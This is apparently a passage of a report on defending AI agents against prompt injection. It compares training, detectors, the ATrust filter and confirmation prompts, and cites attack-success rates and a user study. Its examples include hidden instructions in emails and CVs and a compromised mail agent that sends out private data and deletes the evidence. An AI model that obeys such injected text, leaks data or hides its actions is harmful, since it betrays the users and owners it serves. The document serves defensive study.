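Tokens, labels and proxies limit what an agent can do once an attacker has misled it. Products usually include two other protections. The model may ignore the attacker's instruction, and if it doesn't, a confirmation prompt may let the user reject the action.

### Training a model to rank instructions

The roles in a prompt affect a model's behaviour because developers train it to respond to them, using examples in which two sources conflict. In a typical example, a user asks for a summary of a web page that contains an instruction to do something else. The example includes one response that summarises the page and one that follows the page's instruction, and training makes the first more likely and the second less likely. *ATrust* (Zhang and Lu, 2026) cites SecAlign as a method that trains on preferences of this kind.

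With enough varied examples, the model learns a general ranking in which the developer's rules come before the user's requests and text returned by a tool has no authority of its own. Because this ranking is learned from examples, the model follows it least reliably in situations unlike them. Developers also need examples in which the user does want the model to follow outside text, such as the steps in an installation manual.

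Training can continue after release. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025) reports that OpenAI found a new class of attacks on its browser agent through internal testing, then released a retrained model with stronger safeguards around it. OpenAI also warned that the threat was unlikely to disappear soon.

### Detectors

A detector is a separate program that screens text before the agent acts on it. If it finds an injection, it may discard the whole text or cut out the suspicious part. A vendor can add a detector to any model and update the detector without retraining the agent.

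The same sentence can be an attack in one task and essential in another. For example, an email might ask the letting agency to send a signed form to a certain address by Friday. A detector that sees only the email can't tell whether the owner was waiting for that request or a fraudster wrote it.

Zhang and Lu measured how much this matters. They used two test sets, AgentDojo, on which Costa and colleagues had tried FIDES, and AgentDyn. AgentDyn has 60 tasks in shopping, daily life and GitHub, with 560 attack cases. To finish these tasks, the agent often has to follow instructions in outside content. The table shows results with GPT-4o. PromptArmor here is a research method that shares its name with the security company.

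| Defence | AgentDojo: tasks completed under attack | AgentDojo: successful attacks | AgentDyn: tasks completed under attack | AgentDyn: successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3% | 46.7% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 18.8% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| PromptArmor (detector) | 21.0% | 8.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| CaMeL | 33.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ATrust | 66.8% | 1.2% | 61.1% | 4.4% |

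On AgentDyn, the two detectors blocked nearly all the attacks, but they also blocked nearly all of the agent's legitimate work. CaMeL completed no tasks, which fits its design, because it fixes its plan before it reads the instructions that the task depends on.

### ATrust

Zhang and Lu's system, ATrust, checks whether each piece of text is needed for the task and leaves out any that isn't. It doesn't try to recognise hostile text.

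1. The trusted information starts with the user's request and nothing else.
2. When a tool returns something, a small model splits it into pieces, each with one complete item of information. It marks each piece as related or unrelated to the task, given everything trusted so far.
3. The software condenses the related pieces, dropping greetings and other padding, and adds them to the trusted information.
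4. The agent chooses its next action with this larger set to guide it, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose the letting agency's owner asks the agent to advertise a flat on a property website, and the site emails a verification code. By the time the agent opens the mailbox, the trusted information includes the site's request for a code, so ATrust can admit the email containing the code. The stranger's enquiry in the same mailbox is unrelated to the advertisement, so ATrust should leave it out, along with any instruction hidden in it.

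The growing record reduced successful attacks, and the special training reduced them more. When Zhang and Lu made the system judge everything against the original request alone, the success rate of attacks on AgentDyn rose from 3.6% to 14.0% with GPT-4o-mini as the agent. When they replaced the specially trained 4-billion-parameter model with a general-purpose one of 480 billion, the rate rose to 35.1%. A model that screens hostile text can also be manipulated by it, and the larger model's size did not make up for the missing training.

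ATrust raised the share of AgentDyn tasks that GPT-4o completed when there was no attack from 53.3% to 63.3%. That is a difference of six tasks out of 60, so it may not hold up in a larger test, though an agent with less irrelevant text to read could well do better. With Claude 3.5 Haiku on AgentDojo, however, the share of tasks completed under attack fell by 6.5 percentage points. All five models in the study are well behind current ones. GPT-4o used only 9% to 16% more tokens with ATrust.

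A bigger weakness is that relevant text can still be false. If the owner asks the agent to pay the landlords this month's rent, an email with a landlord's new bank details is clearly relevant, but a fraudster may have sent it. Zhang and Lu also assume that the companies behind the tools and services are honest, so their results provide little evidence about malicious add-ons or a case like Alibaba Cloud's.

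### Attackers who adapt

Tests that use fixed attacks can overstate the strength of a defence, just as they can for a model. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr and colleagues found that many defences with excellent scores against fixed attacks failed when attackers adapted to them.

Zhang and Lu did test ATrust this way. An automated method that rewords attacks raised the success rate on AgentDyn from 3.6% to 8.3%, and a handwritten sentence vouching for the sources of the text raised it to 12.1%. Both figures are far below the unprotected agent's 50.2%, although that agent faced only the original attacks. A patient attacker could probably exceed 12.1%, because the handwritten sentence was about the simplest trick that an attacker who knew the system might try.

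### What developers report

Developers now publish prompt injection results for their own models, including some from outside testers. Two articles in The Decoder, *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, give results from a test by the security company Gray Swan. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, and Digital Applied (2026) gives those for Claude Fable 5 from its system card, the developer's published document on a model's safety tests.

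| Model | What the test covered | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan's general test | 1 | 4.7% |
| | | 10 | 33.6% |
| | | 100 | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | 0% |
| | Computer use through the screen | 1 | 17.8% |
| | | 200 | 78.6% |
| | The same, with added safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, with an adaptive attacker | 200 per scenario | 2.09% |
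| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, with an adaptive attacker | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 2.0% |
| | Browser use, 129 scenarios | Unclear | 0% |

Opus 4.6 withstood every attempt in a restricted coding environment but gave way in more than three-quarters of cases when it worked through a screen. An owner who read only the coding result would not have known about this weakness.

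Opus 4.8 has a worse coding score than the older Opus 4.6, probably because it faced a stronger attacker. That makes Fable 5's 0.41% more impressive than the older 0%. Only two of the results clearly come from an adaptive attacker, meaning one that adjusted its attacks to the model.

The absence of successful attacks against Opus 5 in the browser is also not conclusive. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of what attackers will try, a true success rate of 2.3% would produce no successes 5% of the time. They aren't a random sample, because attackers will look for something the testers missed.

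These models already have successors. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the version before Fable 5.2, describes it as the company's most robust model to date on an outside test of indirect injection. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test it includes, but warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, as "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than GPT-5.6 Sol, and mentions tests in browsing and office settings. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was among the models compared with Opus 4.5 by Gray Swan, where attack success rates against other models reached 92%, but it is too old to predict how Gemini 4 would do.

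These comparisons suggest steady improvement, but an owner can't use them to estimate how often an attack would succeed. That rate also depends on how the attack reaches the model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports a low failure rate when attackers typed directly to GPT-5.6 and a higher one when the attack arrived through tools or outside content, as it could on any morning for the letting agency's agent.

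The tests also have gaps. Anthropic divides its own injection tests for Fable 5.1 into coding, computer use and browser use. None of these categories corresponds to a group chat with outsiders or to a false memory that the agent saved earlier.

### A 1% success rate over 100 attempts

A low success rate can still be dangerous if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. After 300 attempts it is about 95%.

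An owner therefore needs to know whether a percentage is a share of attempts or of scenarios. If 0.41% of single attempts succeeded, 200 independent attempts would have a 56% chance of at least one success. If 0.41% were the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts succeeded, the agent would be much safer.

Real attack attempts aren't independent. If each attempt against Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one would succeed 38% of the time in ten attempts and 99% of the time in 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. For Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen, 200 independent attempts at 17.8% each would almost certainly include a success, but in about a fifth of the cases every attempt failed.

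An average attack success rate is not enough to predict how often repeated attempts will succeed, mainly because cases differ. An average of 1% could mean that every case has a 1% chance, or that one case in 100 always succeeds and the others never do. After 100 attempts at each case, attackers would have succeeded at least once in about 63% of cases in the first situation, but only 1% in the second. Retrying similar wording against the same model also adds little to the chance of success, because whatever made the model refuse once will often make it refuse again.

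Xiong and colleagues found that an attacker who learns from each failure is more likely to succeed. A defender can also learn, and may block a sender after the tenth odd email.

None of this helps much against large-scale fraud, where the attacker doesn't care which owners they defraud. Suppose an attacker sends one email to 10,000 agents, and each has a 1% chance of obeying it. The attacker can expect about 100 successes, whether or not the attempts are independent.

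### What a confirmation prompt can show

If the model obeys a hostile instruction, the user may still be asked to approve the action, but the value of that request depends on what it shows. Blockchain News describes an OpenAI safeguard called Safe Url, which is meant to detect when ChatGPT is about to send sensitive information from a conversation to a third party. The software either shows the user exactly what would be sent and asks for confirmation, or blocks the action. Showing the data makes the request much more useful than a general one for permission to open a web page.

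But a prompt normally describes one step, while the harm may come from a chain of steps. The letting agency's owner might see these four requests.

| Request | What the owner can check | What the request leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Send the tenants' bank details to this address? | The file and the recipient | A stranger's email suggested it |
| Forward this invoice to the accounts department? | The address, letter by letter | Somebody may pay the invoice because the owner forwarded it |
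| Remember that the agency prefers this plumber? | Whether it sounds right | The preference came from an email, and the agent will rely on it for months |
| Run this add-on's script? | The name, and perhaps the code | What the script will do with the files it finds |

The first request gives the owner a good chance to stop the attack. The other three look like ordinary office work, and an agent working as intended would make them too. The owner most needs to know whose words led to a request, but the software can show this only if it has tracked where those words came from, for example with the labels used in information-flow control.

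The wording also matters, because an agent misled by an attacker may write a misleading description of its own action. Safe Url partly avoids this by showing the actual data. For a payment, the equivalent would be to show the amount and account number from the payment system, without the agent's explanation of why the payment is due.

### Do people notice a compromised agent?

In February 2026, Li, Dai and colleagues reported an experiment on this in *Are You Sure?* with 303 people, who were mostly young and well educated. About half used language models every day. Each participant worked with an agent on three of nine realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, answering email or planning a trip. Every agent was compromised, but the participants didn't know the study was about security. In one task, hidden text in a CV changed the ranking of candidates. In another, the mail agent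 sent out private information and deleted the evidence.

Participants saw one of three kinds of warning. Li and colleagues then asked them whether they had noticed anything unusual, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

| Warning | Noticed something |
|---|---|
| A notice at the start | 8.6% |
| A reminder beside every reply | 20.0% |
| An alert that interrupted the task when the output was suspicious | 25.0% |

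Far fewer people could explain what was wrong. Participants correctly identified the attack 2.7% of the time with the notice and, it appears, 17.2% of the time with the alert.

Li and colleagues describe three balanced groups of 101, 103 and 99 people, but their results tables list 183, 60 and 60. The reported percentages match only the second set, and only if they are percentages of tasks rather than people. On that reading, participants noticed something in 47 of 549 tasks with the notice, 36 of 180 with the reminder and 45 of 180 with the alert, which together give the reported overall rate of 14.1%. The share of people who noticed at least one attack was higher, at 85 of 303.

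If the groups were that uneven, they may have differed in more than the warning they saw. The gap between the notice and the alert is still large enough to take seriously. The gap between the reminder and the alert is only nine tasks and could be due to chance. Chance could also explain why technical experts did slightly worse than other people with the notice (6.8% against 9.6%), which Li and colleagues call an "expert's paradox".

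The alert's effect varied a lot between tasks. With it, the rate rose from 6.3% to 40% for the cover letter and from 9.8% to 50% for the web search, where people could check the result quickly, but only from 9.3% to 15% for email and from 7.9% to 15% for the trip. Email is the closest of these tasks to the letting agency's morning, and even there the alert had the advantage of appearing when something really was wrong. A real detector would miss some attacks and interrupt some legitimate work.

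Knowing that a task was dangerous did little to help participants notice attacks. They rated the medical task as the most serious, but noticed only 7.3% of the attacks in it. Warnings could also backfire. Many people who saw a reminder or an alert but still missed the attack trusted the agent more afterwards. One said that the alert improved their "overall sense of safety".

Every task contained an attack, so the experiment can't show how often people would suspect an honest agent. It also lasted about 40 minutes and didn't put participants' own money or data at risk. People might be more careful with their own bank accounts, but they might also stop reading the alerts after a month.

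### How much weight judgement can bear

There is a good case for relying on the model and the user, because a written rule has to anticipate the task and an agent's owner may ask for anything. Strict rules blocked the letting agency from offering an enquirer a viewing time, although a capable model could tell that the time was safe to share and the bank details were not. On AgentDyn, the agent could still complete tasks under the defence that judged each piece of text in context, but it completed none under CaMeL's fixed plan. A model's judgement can also catch harm that every rule permits. For example, the model can stop and ask about an unusual thirtieth refund in a week, even if each refund is below the limit.

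This approach also suits owners who have no security staff. The letting agency would never write a policy for each field in its tenants' records, but it gets a more resistant model whenever the vendor releases one. The owner also knows things that no label records, such as whether a landlord has really changed banks.

These protections tend to fail together. Agents that use the same model share its weaknesses, so wording that works on one may work on thousands until the vendor retrains the model. If the model misses an attack, an owner who relies on the agent's summary may miss it too. Some attacks, such as a hostile script in an add-on, bypass the model's judgment.

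Suppose the model stops 99% of attacks and the owner notices a quarter of the rest, as participants did with the interrupting alert. The share that gets through falls from 1% to 0.75%. If the owner notices only 15%, the rate for email, it falls to 0.85%. Moving the tenants' bank details to a folder that the agent can't open would protect them from all of these attacks.
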